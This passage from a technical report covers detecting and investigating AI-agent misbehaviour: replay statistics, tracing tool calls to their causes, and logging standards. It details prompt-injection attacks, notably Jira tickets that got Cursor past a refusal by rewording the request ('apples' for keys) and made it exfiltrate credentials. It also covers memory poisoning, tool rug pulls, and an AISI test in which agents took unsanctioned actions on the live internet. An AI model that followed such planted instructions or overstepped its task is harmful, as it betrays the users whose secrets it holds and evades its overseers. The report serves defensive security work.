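A team can handle the changes it controls by recording the model and system prompt versions with each session and rebuilding the baseline when either changes. To detect unannounced changes by a provider, it can send a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals and check whether the answers shift.

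### Rules that don't depend on wording

Some detection rules are largely unaffected by this variation. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that operators check an agent's actions and their arguments before execution, instead of checking only the text. A rule that forbids agents to email attachments outside the company gives the same result however the model phrases the message, and still works after a model update.

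Such a rule should describe the effect of an action. A rule that searches for a particular delete command will miss the line of Python that does the same thing. An endpoint sensor can record the deletion itself, so a rule based on that event catches both. Rules based on destinations have the same advantage, because data must be sent to some destination regardless of what the agent wrote to send it.

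### How much one replay proves

An analyst who suspects a file can run it on an isolated machine, where it will usually repeat what it did before, although some malware detects the isolation and does nothing harmful. An agent may behave differently each time it runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which agents operate business web applications, the same model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. If an agent leaks data and then behaves well in a replay, the analyst learns little about the leak.

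The number of replays needed depends on how often the failure occurs. If it occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the analyst needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure probability per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
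|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a small failure rate *p*, an analyst needs about 3/*p* replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A failure in one run out of a hundred is serious for an agent that handles thousands of sessions a day, yet an analyst would need 299 replays to have that chance of seeing it. Twenty clean replays rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

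Replays can easily lose their independence without the analyst noticing. If the analyst replays the session at temperature zero on a test server that nobody else is using, the batch is the same every time, so the output will normally be the same too. 299 identical replays then provide no more information than one, and the production server, with its changing load, may have produced different output. Hardware can matter too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that at temperature zero, changing the type or number of GPUs and the batch size moved one reasoning model's score on a mathematics test by up to 9% (one standard deviation).

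### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to obtain *p*. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models, partly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that agents had gone beyond their task in one such test, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

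Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, for which the formula would give 36 replays. But the 122 runs covered seven models and two test environments. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gives the number of runs for both models, which is enough to split the total by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
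|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 104 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | unknown |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 36 |

No model in the test had a rate near the pooled figure of 8%, so an investigator who used it would run far too few replays for GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly three times as many as needed for Mythos 5. The rates for individual models are also uncertain, since one affected run in 35 is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 15%.

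AISI says that in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, so the figures combine results from more than one task. The runs also weren't fully independent, since later agents could find material that earlier ones had left online. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so a company can't use the figures to estimate how often its own agents would do something similar.

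The way AISI found the problem supports the case for rules on destinations. On 28 July, general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. But the first unsanctioned actions dated from 25 July, about three days before the alert, and AISI was not monitoring the agents' behaviour during the test.

### What can't be regenerated

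AISI's staff found out what had happened by searching the saved transcripts of all the runs with automated tools and then reading them. They didn't need to make the agents misbehave again. Another 122 runs could have helped estimate the rates, but they would have produced different incidents.

The model's original output is therefore the first thing to save. In principle, anyone with the same weights, context, settings, random seed and numerical conditions can reproduce it. An organisation that runs its own model with batch-independent kernels can come close to this, but a customer of a hosted model can't, because the numerical conditions depend on other customers' requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs from thousands of fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's service still diverged at a small number of positions.

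The operator needs to save the context exactly as the model received it, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. A link to a web page isn't enough, because an attacker who planted an instruction there may have removed it by the time anyone looks. The operator also needs to save the results that tools returned, because the same database query may return something different a day later. The record should include the model version and settings too, although the provider may update the model without changing its version name, or later withdraw it.

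With these records, an investigator can load the saved context from just before the harmful tool call and run that one inference several hundred times, on the same model if it is still available. This is more useful than replaying the whole session because it takes much less compute and gives an estimate of how often the model makes that call from that context. If the investigator then removes a suspicious sentence from the context and repeats the test, a large drop in the rate is good evidence that the sentence caused the call.

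## Why are chains of inferences and tool calls hard to follow?

An investigator with a saved context can test whether one sentence caused one tool call. But a session may contain dozens of calls, and the company may allow each one even though together they steal a password. Tasks in the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from Uber's experience average 28.5 tool calls. A session of 28 calls has 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 pairs in which an earlier result might have influenced a later call, and no field in the trace marks which pairs did.

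### The Agent Flayer attack

At Black Hat USA 2025, the security company Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on AI agents, as reported in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. One of them targets the code editor Cursor when a developer has connected it to Jira through MCP. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so anyone who can send an email can write text that a developer's agent will later read.

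In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the first malicious ticket asked for API keys, and Cursor refused. The next asked for "apples" instead, and Cursor found an access token in the code repository and sent it out. Willison's *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* adds that the ticket presented the instructions as an error value in base64, an encoding that makes text look like a meaningless string. Another ticket told Cursor to look outside the repository for "waffles", meaning AWS credentials (keys to an Amazon cloud account). Cursor found the dummy credentials Zenity had planted and prepared a web request with them in the address. Zenity had switched off automatic execution for that test, so the request waited for approval.

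Li and colleagues emulated the attack at Uber to test their detector. An email created a ticket with hidden instructions. Cursor fetched the ticket, read local configuration files and sent credentials out by HTTP. The detector used the agent's trace to flag the injected instructions, the access to credentials and the outbound transfer. Li and colleagues published no operating system, network or Jira records of the emulation, so most of the table below is inferred from how these components normally work. "D" marks what they documented and "I" marks inferences.

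| Step | Operating system on the laptop | Network | Tool's own log | Agent's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An outsider's email becomes a Jira ticket | Nothing (I) | Nothing from the laptop (I) | Jira: a new ticket from the support system (I) | Nothing (I) |
| 2. Cursor fetches the ticket for the developer | A connection from Cursor or a local MCP server (I) | Encrypted traffic to Jira (I) | Jira: access by the developer's account, if it logs reads (I) | Ticket text with the injected instructions (D) |
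| 3. The model asks to read files | A connection to the model service (I) | Encrypted traffic to the model service (I) | Model service: one more inference (I) | A new tool call, perhaps with stated reasons (I) |
| 4. Cursor reads configuration files | File reads by Cursor or a shell (I) | Nothing until the next inference sends the contents to the model service (I) | Usually no separate log (I) | Access to credentials (D) |
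| 5. Cursor sends the credentials out | A connection from Cursor or a child process (I) | A new destination, with the data hidden if the request uses HTTPS (I) | Attacker's server: the full request, which the company can't obtain (I) | The outbound transfer (D) |

A company has good reasons to allow each step. Support systems are supposed to create tickets, developers ask agents about tickets, and coding agents need to read files and make web requests.

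A detector could instead look for the whole sequence, in which an agent reads text from outside, then reads a secret, then contacts an outside server. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". But an agent could complete the same sequence while handling a legitimate ticket about a failed AWS login, by reading the ticket, checking the AWS configuration and making a test request to Amazon. An unfamiliar destination would help distinguish the attack from the repair, but Zenity points out that Cursor could also leak the secret by posting it as a comment on the Jira ticket, and some companies copy such comments back to the customer. The analyst then has to find out which text caused the agent to read the file.

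### One context, many possible causes

EDR has an easier version of this problem. On Linux, a process usually starts another program by copying itself with the system call *fork*, and the copy then loads the new program with *execve*. The kernel carries out both calls, so a sensor that records them can rebuild the tree of parent and child processes without guessing. The tree has gaps, because a program can ask a system service to start another program, and the service then appears as the parent. Still, every link in it is a recorded event. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring tool that builds such a tree but has to use timing and matching text to connect a model's output to the processes that follow it.

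The kernel has no equivalent record for an inference. *AgentSentry* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, describes the agent's next action as

*a* = *T*(*c*)

where *T* is the language model and *c* is the context, which holds the dialogue, tool outputs, retrieved text and stored memory together. The trace can prove that the Jira ticket was in *c* when the model asked to read the credentials file. It also proves this for the developer's request, the system prompt and every earlier tool result still in the context. Each of them is a possible cause.

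An agent's own explanation of why it read a file is unreliable. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a hijacked model can invent a justification for its actions. The reasoning that many models write before a tool call has the same weakness, because the same model produces it.

Access to the model's internals is of limited help. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers applied to a model's internal state) to distinguish instructions from data. They found that a probe can make this distinction without identifying what would change the model's next action. In simulated attacks, editing the internal state at the injected text or just before the action made attacks succeed less often, while edits at random positions had little effect. This is useful evidence about how injection works, but a customer of a hosted model cannot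 access its internal state.

Replaying the inference with a passage removed needs no such access. If *c*₋ᵢ is the context with passage *i* replaced by neutral text, one measure of the passage's influence on action *a* is

Δᵢ = *P*(*a* | *c*) − *P*(*a* | *c*₋ᵢ)

If Cursor reads the credentials file in 90 of 100 runs with the ticket and in one of 100 without it, Δ for the ticket is about 0.89, and the ticket is almost certainly the cause.

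An attacker can defeat the simple version of this test by writing the instruction twice, once in the ticket and once in a comment below it. If either copy is enough to hijack the agent, removing one leaves the rate at 90%, and both passages get a Δ of about zero. The investigator has to remove them together. But *n* passages form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, more than a million for 20 passages, so in practice the investigator must guess which groups to try.

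### When the wording doesn't survive

An agent can run many inferences between reading an instruction and carrying out the harmful act. In the AWS test, Cursor had to search local folders before it found the credentials, and every result went into the context after the ticket.

Searching the later tool calls for words from the ticket won't reliably connect them to it. Zenity's ticket left out the path *~/.aws/credentials*. The model inferred it from a description of a folder whose name starts with ".a" and a file whose name starts with "cr". The final request did contain the ticket's web address, so a text search would connect the ticket to the request's destination but not to the file read.

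*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of content changing form. Hidden instructions on a web page direct a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, reworded in an analyst's style. The report reveals the patient's illness and treatment without repeating an exact phrase from the note. The paper's auditing tool, NeuroTaint, compares meanings as well as words, but repeated rewording weakens the match. Seven of the 13 data flows it missed in the main test had passed through several rewording steps.

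Text can also influence an agent's action without supplying any of the data the action uses. In another of the paper's examples, a planted search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before it runs any code. The agent calls a different tool from the one it would otherwise have used, but the data it sends is its own research. A monitor that tracks only the data can't show why the agent made the call, because none of that data came from the planted text.

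### Work that happens somewhere else

An agent's trace ends at the tool's interface. If Cursor uses a remote MCP server to fetch a ticket, the trace contains the request and the returned text, but not what the server did in between. If Cursor runs a build script, the operating system records the programs that the script starts, but not the identifier of the tool call behind them. When tools run inside the agent's own process, the operating system attributes everything they do to that process, so it's hard to tell apart two tools that are reading files at the same time.

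The Agent Flayer attack also begins before the agent has a session to trace. The support system receives the email and turns it into a ticket, perhaps days before a developer opens Cursor. To find out who sent the instructions, an investigator has to go from the agent's trace to Jira's history and then to the support system's mail records. Those systems belong to different vendors and may keep their logs for different lengths of time.

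### Memory and handovers

Many agents can save notes and retrieve them in later sessions, so an attack can start in one session and finish in another. Suppose Cursor had a memory and, on reading the malicious ticket, had saved the note "for errors of this type, check the debugging site and include the credential strings". A week later, a developer reports a similar error, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the credentials to the site. The trace of that second session shows the agent following a note from its own memory, but the ticket that led to the note appears only in the trace of the first session, when nothing was stolen.

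Cai and colleagues deal with this by storing a source label with each saved note and restoring the label when the agent retrieves the note. In tests with Mem0, a memory system for agents, the method found seven of the ten harmful or suspicious flows, its lowest detection rate among the 20 agent frameworks they tried. It also can't recover the origin of notes already saved without a label.

A similar problem arises when one agent gives work to another. A planning agent might read the ticket and tell a second agent to "find the file in the home folder that starts with cr". The second agent has every reason to obey its planner, and its context may not include the ticket. Someone who reviewed only the second agent's trace would see it following instructions correctly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, points out that a log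 can record that an agent produced a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without it. Finding which agent in a group is to blame therefore requires an experiment as well as a log.

The number of records also grows quickly. Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding agents working together on one project and still had 3,153 events after their software merged related ones.

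### Whose name is in the log

Cursor acts with the developer's accounts, so Jira's access log would list the developer as the reader of the ticket, and the operating system would record the file reads under the developer's user name. If the attacker later used the stolen AWS keys, Amazon's logs would list the account the keys belong to. The attacker would appear in these records only as the sender of a support email.

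Willison (2025) describes the same confusion in an attack that the security company Cato demonstrated against the MCP server from Atlassian, the maker of Jira. An outsider submits a support ticket, an employee asks an AI tool to process it, and the tool carries out the ticket's instructions with the employee's privileges. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. The problem is older than AI, but agents make it more common because they accept requests in ordinary language from anyone whose text they read.

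It is worth giving the agent its own account, because an investigator can then separate what the agent did from what the developer did by hand. But an investigator still can't tell from the account whether the agent was following the developer's instructions or the ticket's, since it would use the same account either way.

### Recorded links and inferred links

Wang and colleagues sort the links in an agent's trace by how they become known. The agent's software records some links as it runs. People or models infer others afterwards, and the agent declares some itself, for example by citing a source. The table applies this scheme to the Jira case.

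| Link in the Jira case | Wang and colleagues' term | How an investigator can know it |
|---|---|---|
| The email led to the ticket | Trigger | Recorded, because software creates a ticket whenever an email arrives |
| The ticket was in the context of an inference | Use | Recorded |
| The file read returned the credentials | Generate | Recorded |
| The ticket made the agent look for credentials | Trigger | Inferred |
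| The ticket determined which file the agent read | Depend-on | Inferred |
| The ticket justified reading the file | Support | Inferred, or declared by the agent |

Every link that shows the attack is in the lower half of the table, and more detailed logging doesn't move any of them to the upper half. Even an organisation that stored every token the model reads and writes would still have to test or judge whether the ticket caused the file read. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that designers log at the level of steps and spend the rest of their budget on the ability to replay sessions with parts changed. This seems right for investigations, but a detector that must decide before the credentials leave has much less time for replays.

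They also warn against reporting a single accuracy figure for a graph that mixes recorded and inferred links. The recorded links are nearly always correct, so including them can make the inferred links look more reliable than they are.

### Following data from its source

Researchers have tried to adapt taint tracking, a method from ordinary software. A program marks data from an untrusted source, copies the mark to everything it computes from that data, and checks for the mark before a sensitive operation such as sending a message. This works well when each operation has a few definite inputs. But an inference takes the whole context as input, so a strict tracker would mark everything the model writes after reading the ticket, including a correct bug fix.

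CaMeL, one of the best-known defences, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains the design. One model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A second model reads that data and returns values, but can't call tools. The system also labels data by origin and blocks labelled data from reaching sensitive operations. Microsoft's FIDES combines similar ideas.

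If a developer asks for a summary of a ticket, the planning model can write the whole plan in advance: fetch the ticket, summarise it and show the result. Nothing in the ticket can add a file read to this plan. But if the developer asks the agent to fix the bug described in the ticket, the right steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. Much of a coding agent's usefulness comes from requests like this.

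AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues built, lets the agent read everything and tests each tool call before it runs. It gives the agent a version of the context that keeps the facts in outside text but removes most of the force of any instructions there, then checks whether the agent still proposes roughly the same call. It holds the earlier steps fixed so that the second run doesn't diverge for harmless reasons. In the Jira case, the agent should no longer propose the search for credentials once the ticket's instructions are weakened, so AttriGuard would block the search.

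The next table gives the reported results. "Utility" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

| System | When it works | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Before the agent acts | 0% of fixed attacks succeeded | About 20% less utility, 5 times the tokens |
| AttriGuard | Before each tool call | 0% of fixed attacks succeeded, and 6.6% of attacks adapted to it on Gemini 2.5 | About 3% less utility, twice the tokens |
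| NeuroTaint | After the session | F1 score of 0.93 for finding flows from untrusted sources | 0.25 seconds per unit of the agent's work |

The comparison needs independent confirmation because He and colleagues measured both CaMeL and their own competing system. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the guarantees of such systems hold only where the tracking reaches. If a script on the laptop copies a marked value into a file and another program reads the file, the mark is lost unless someone also tracks the script.

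NeuroTaint's score comes from TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues designed themselves. FIDES scored 0.52 on the same scenarios. Part of the difference arises because FIDES warns about any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, while TaintBench's scoring depends on whether the content or its influence reached the tool. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because of a problem connecting it to them. Without those four, its score would be about 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's. On InjecAgent, a public test of prompt injection, both systems scored above 0.99.

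NeuroTaint tries to detect influence without copied content by asking a language model whether the agent would still have made the call without the suspicious text. The model predicts what a replay would show, which uses only a few hundred tokens. NeuroTaint missed three of the 40 scenarios that depended on this prediction.

### Influence and permission

Even a perfect test of influence might not separate attacks from ordinary work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent looks up Alice's account number with a banking tool, so the tool's output has to influence the transfer. An attacker who plants an instruction to pay Mallory instead also influences the transfer through a tool's output, but without the user's permission.

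To measure the effect, they built 24 pairs of cases with the same permitted action. In one case the user supplied a necessary detail, such as the account number, and in the other a legitimate tool did. They scored each case by how much the user's request supported the action compared with outside text. For both scoring models they used, moving the detail to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than replacing the permitted action with a forbidden one.

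They also tested finished defences. In the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of permitted actions and 36.3% of forbidden ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With AgentWatcher, a monitor that uses a language model to judge influential passages, successful attacks fell from 16% to 0%, but utility also fell, from 60% to 28%.

Ahad and colleagues built the matched cases to isolate the effect of where a detail comes from, so the figures don't measure how often a deployed system would make these errors. In live runs on 14 tasks that were more natural, AttriGuard reduced forbidden outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the user's request. This much better result suggests that influence is a useful warning sign when an attacker openly contradicts the user, but a poor one when a legitimate task depends on outside information.

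He et al. exclude from AttriGuard's aims cases where the user hands the decision to untrusted text, such as the request "Complete the to-do list in this file" when an attacker can edit the file. The Jira case can come close to this. A developer who asks for help with a ticket hasn't agreed to a search for AWS keys, but one who tells Cursor to follow the troubleshooting steps in the ticket has, on a literal reading, asked for whatever the steps contain. An investigator could then correctly trace every tool call to the ticket and still have to ask the developer what they meant the request to cover.

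## What would a runtime detection layer have to record?

A security team investigating the Jira attack would need the text of the ticket, the tool calls that followed it and a record of what those calls did on the laptop. Much of this would be gone unless the company had already arranged to save it. Choosing what to save is the first step in building a runtime detection layer, which is the set of sensors, records, detection logic and response controls used to monitor an AI system while it runs.

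Uber's ADR is a good starting point because the company runs it on its own employees' machines, more than 7,200 of them. For each agent session, the sensor that Li and colleagues describe collects four classes of data:

- the user's prompts
- the agent's written reasoning
- the MCP tool calls, in order, with their arguments and results
- the environment, which means the configuration of the MCP servers and the Python and JavaScript packages on the machine

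In the Jira case, the prompt would show that the developer wanted help with a ticket. The tool results would contain the ticket and its hidden instructions, the tool calls would show the file read and the web request, and the environment data would show that the laptop was connected to Jira. From these records, an analyst could work out that the agent had stopped following the developer, and at roughly what point.

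The analyst still couldn't tell from these four classes whether the developer had approved the web request, or what the stolen key gave access to. The classes also omit notes in an agent's memory and messages to other agents. Uber may well keep some of this in other systems, but then someone has to join the records.

### The field list

This table extends Uber's four classes to ten groups of records. For each group, the last column gives a question that an investigator couldn't answer without those records.

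| Group | What to record | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | Model version, temperature and other sampling settings, system prompt version | Did the behaviour start when the model or its instructions changed? |
| User's request | Exact text and any attached files | Did anyone ask for this? |
| Retrieved material | Exact text, its source and the time of retrieval | Which document contained the planted instruction, and who could edit it? |
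| Output | Everything the model wrote, with any available reasoning text | Did the model request the action, or did other software start it? |
| Tools | Definitions, arguments and results | What did the agent send, and where? |
| Identity and permissions | The user, the agent's account, and the rights of both at the time | Could the stolen key open production systems? |
| Memory writes | The note, the session that wrote it and the text it came from | Which earlier session planted this instruction? |
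| Messages between agents | Sender, receiver, text and both session identifiers | Did this order come from the user or from a document that another agent had read? |
| Approvals and refusals | The proposed action, what the user saw, and who or what decided | Did an employee knowingly allow it? |
| System events | Processes, file access and connections | What did the build script do once the agent had started it? |

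Several of these groups pass through the context, so the simplest design would save the whole context at every inference. This wastes space, because each context repeats most of the previous one. If a session has *n* inferences and each adds *k* tokens, the saved contexts add up to

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. A session with 28 tool calls, one at a time, has 29 inferences. If each adds 2,000 tokens, the total is 870,000 tokens, although the session contains only 58,000 tokens of different text.

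A detection layer uses less storage if it saves each message once and records, for each inference, an ordered list of the messages in context. The list matters because many agents shorten or drop old messages when a session gets long. Without it, an investigator might attribute the model's request for the file to a ticket that had already left the context.

A runtime detection layer would also have to record tool definitions, because the model reads them too. Whoever runs an MCP server can hide an instruction in a tool's description, or change the description after a company has approved the tool. The second attack, called a "tool rug pull", is one of the 17 techniques Li and colleagues test. To catch it, a company can save each version of a definition once and attach that version's hash to each call.

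A tool's definition contains only its author's account of what the tool does, so the source code is worth recording too. When Li and colleagues removed their detector's access to the tools' source code, the share of attacks it caught fell from 67% to 57%. Removing its threat intelligence or the company's policies had less effect. The code usually isn't available for a remote server that another company runs, so the address and version number may be all there is to record.

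The layer needs to record permissions as they stood at the time of the call, because an administrator may change them later. In the same tests, ADR caught only one of five attacks that abused permissions, its worst result in any category. Five cases are too few to show that the missing field was the cause, but the result is consistent with the absence of permissions from Uber's list. Recording the user's job is also useful, because some of ADR's alerts at Uber were triggered by the company's own security testers using real attack techniques. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should take the type of user into account.

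The layer should record refusals, which are easy to leave out because no action follows them. Cursor refused the first of Zenity's malicious tickets before it followed the second, and a team that had logged the refusal could have looked for other tickets from the same sender. An approval record should include the text that the user saw, since a dialog box may show a short summary in place of the full command. It should also show whether a person or an automatic rule gave the approval.

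Reasoning text is worth saving where it exists, but a provider may hide it or supply only a summary, and even the full text can be an unreliable guide to what the model does. In an exercise at Uber, an attacker told an agent to download and run a script, supposedly to test a sandbox. ADR caught the attack by comparing the agent's reasoning with its tool calls. Li and colleagues don't report testing the detector without the reasoning text, so it's unclear how much the text contributed.

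### A record of one tool call

Suppose the agent in the Jira case opens a shell to read the developer's AWS keys. A record of that one call might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Host | LT-2291 |
| Session | conv-7f3a |
| Inference that requested the call | resp-19c2 |
| Tool call | call-04b8 |
| Tool | run_shell, definition hash 8e41c7 |
| Arguments | cat ~/.aws/credentials |
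| Result | Separate file obj-5530, with the secret replaced by the label key-A |
| User and account | m.lee; the agent uses the same account |
| Decision | Automatic, under the rule "read-only commands" |
| New process | 18244, start time 14:03:22.431 |
| Parent process | 17090, start time 13:41:07.902 |

The session identifier links the tool call to the developer's request and to everything else in the session. The inference identifier points to the exact context the model received, including the ticket. The tool call identifier matches the call to its result, which would otherwise be difficult when an agent makes several calls at once.

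The last two rows connect the tool call to the operating system. The EDR sensor separately records process 18244, including its command line and parent. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so a reliable match needs the host, process number and start time. Processes the shell starts will normally appear in the EDR data as descendants of 18244, so this one match can link all the activity of a long build script to the tool call that started it.

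The match fails if the agent reads the file from within its own process, because the record can then contain only the agent's own process ID, 17090. The analyst must instead match the file path and the time.

The decision row would probably interest an investigator most, because it shows that nobody approved the command and that a rule meant for harmless commands allowed it. Reading a file changes nothing on the machine, so *cat* counts as read-only even when the file contains keys.

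### OpenTelemetry

A company can base this format on fields that two open projects have published for AI. One is OpenTelemetry, a standard that developers use to record how their software performs. Its basic record, a span, describes one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define spans for inference, retrieval and tool execution, among others. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add spans for creating and invoking an agent, with the agent's identifier, name and version.

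Each attribute has a requirement level. For an inference, only the operation type, such as "chat", and the provider's name are always required. The session identifier and the name of the requested model are required when they're available. Temperature, token counts and the name of the model that generated the response are recommended. The two model names can differ because a provider may answer a request for "gpt-4" with a specific dated version.

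Most of what an investigator would want to read is in the lowest level, opt-in, including the system prompt, the messages to and from the model, the tool definitions, the arguments and results of tool calls, and the retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for leaving this content off by default. It is large and often sensitive, and regulations may apply to it. But under the default settings, a company's record of the Jira attack would show that an agent had used a shell tool, without including the command or the ticket.

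The record can be incomplete even with the opt-in fields turned on. For a retrieved document, the conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score. These don't preserve the document's text, so the operator also needs to capture it, either in the retrieval record or in the messages sent to the model. Software may also truncate the recorded messages, and an attacker who knows the limit can put an instruction after it.

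Sampling is a bigger problem. Developers looking for slow requests often keep only a fraction of their spans, since a sample is enough to measure speed. If they keep one session in ten at random, any particular attack has a 90% chance of being missing. OpenTelemetry partly allows for this by recommending that software which uploads content to separate storage do so whether or not the sampler keeps the span.

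Joining records also takes extra work. The attributes for a tool execution include the call's identifier but not the session's, so unless a developer adds the session identifier, an analyst has to go through the trace that links the spans. The tool span also has no attribute for the process that the tool started. The conventions come from performance monitoring, where few people need to know which process a tool started.

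The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists additions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including tool call details, MCP, retrieval and a count of reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository. According to Wang (2026), in a post for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, the new repository had no official release by 21 August, and the conventions were still labelled "Development".

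Unstable attribute names can cause a security team to miss alerts. Version 1.37 replaced *gen_ai.system* with *gen_ai.provider.name*. Software written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old names unless someone changes a setting, so two agents in the same company may record the same fact under different names. A detection rule that searches only for the new name will skip the older agent without reporting an error.

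### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events, meant to let a team search records from many products without translating each one first. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. A profile is a group of extra fields that a product can attach to an ordinary event.

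lmodel's *Class* pages, an independent rendering of the schema, show that the AI profile attaches to three kinds of event: API activity, datastore activity and process activity. The third is the most useful for joining records. An EDR product could put the agent's session identifier directly on the event for a new shell, and an analyst could then get from the process to the session without comparing timestamps. The sensor would first have to obtain the identifier from the agent, and nothing in the schema makes the agent supply it.

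The profile has two parts. One describes the model. The other, the message context, has nine fields in the list published by Tenzir, which makes software for handling security data:

- an identifier and a name, which can hold the session or conversation identifier
- the client application and the service that handled the request
- the role of the AI component, as a number and as text, with values such as assistant, tool, agent and retriever
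- token counts for the prompt, the response and both together

None of these fields contains an approval, the text of a prompt or the arguments of a tool call. The application field, the service field or both must be present, and the rest are recommended or optional.

VentureBeat gives an example of how a team could use these records. A customer support bot starts including internal troubleshooting advice in its answers. The team can see which model handled the conversation and how the token counts changed. A sudden rise in prompt tokens might mean that someone gave the bot a large hidden prompt. That is a fair reason to investigate, but a customer who pastes in a long error log would cause the same rise. An instruction like the one in Zenity's tickets is only a few sentences long and might not cause a noticeable rise.

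OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, fills part of the gap with an extension. Its *AOS tracing with OCSF* describes how to record an agent's tool use as a type of API activity, so that existing monitoring products can take it in. AWS, which helped found OCSF, reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun work on integrating the two.

The next table compares both standards with the field list. The OpenTelemetry column describes the conventions as they were before they moved to the new repository.

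| Group | OpenTelemetry | OCSF's AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | Model and settings; system prompt text is opt-in | Model only |
| User's request | Opt-in | Token count only |
| Retrieved material | Source identifier; documents are opt-in | A role for the retriever |
| Output | Opt-in | Token count only |
| Tools | Name and call identifier; the rest is opt-in | A role for the tool |
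| Identity and permissions | Agent's identifier and version, no permissions | Application and service, no permissions |
| Memory writes | No standard operation | None |
| Messages between agents | Agent invocation; messages are opt-in | Roles for the agent and the orchestrator |
| Approvals and refusals | No dedicated field | None |
| System events | No link to the new process | Can attach to a process event |

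A team could record the agent's work in OpenTelemetry and the events on the machine in OCSF, with the same session identifier in both. Approvals, permissions and memory writes would still need custom fields. OpenTelemetry allows custom operation names, so a developer can already define one for memory writes, but another company's detection product won't be able to interpret it.

Guidance from the US standards agency, NIST, is more general. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), an initial preliminary draft published that December, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Profiles of that framework describe security outcomes for an organisation to aim for, so a team that follows one still has to choose its own log fields.

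### The danger of full content

Uber's results show why a company might want to keep the full text of its agents' sessions, and why doing so might be risky. ADR found hundreds of serious credential exposures, in 26 categories, where employees had accidentally shared a secret outside the company's network. The security team then arranged with the owners to replace the credentials. But to find such secrets, the system has to process the prompts that contain them. An intruder who reached a store of unprotected traces could find keys, source code and customers' personal data from across the company.

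Li and colleagues describe how Uber protects the stored data. An automated scan removes secrets where possible. Only security staff have access, and only as much as their work requires. Uber encrypts the data on its way to storage, and the storage is auditable. The company's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before its launch. Uber keeps the records for 13 months.

Redaction won't always be possible, because a scan finds secrets by their form. Cloud keys follow known patterns, and random strings stand out statistically, but an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence does neither. For a related scan, which blocks prompts that contain credentials, Li and colleagues report a precision of 97.2%, with 206 correct detections and six false ones. They don't report how many credentials it missed, which matters more for redaction. Personal information is even harder to detect.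 For example, no pattern would have caught the patient note that Cai and colleagues' research agent reworded in an analyst's style.

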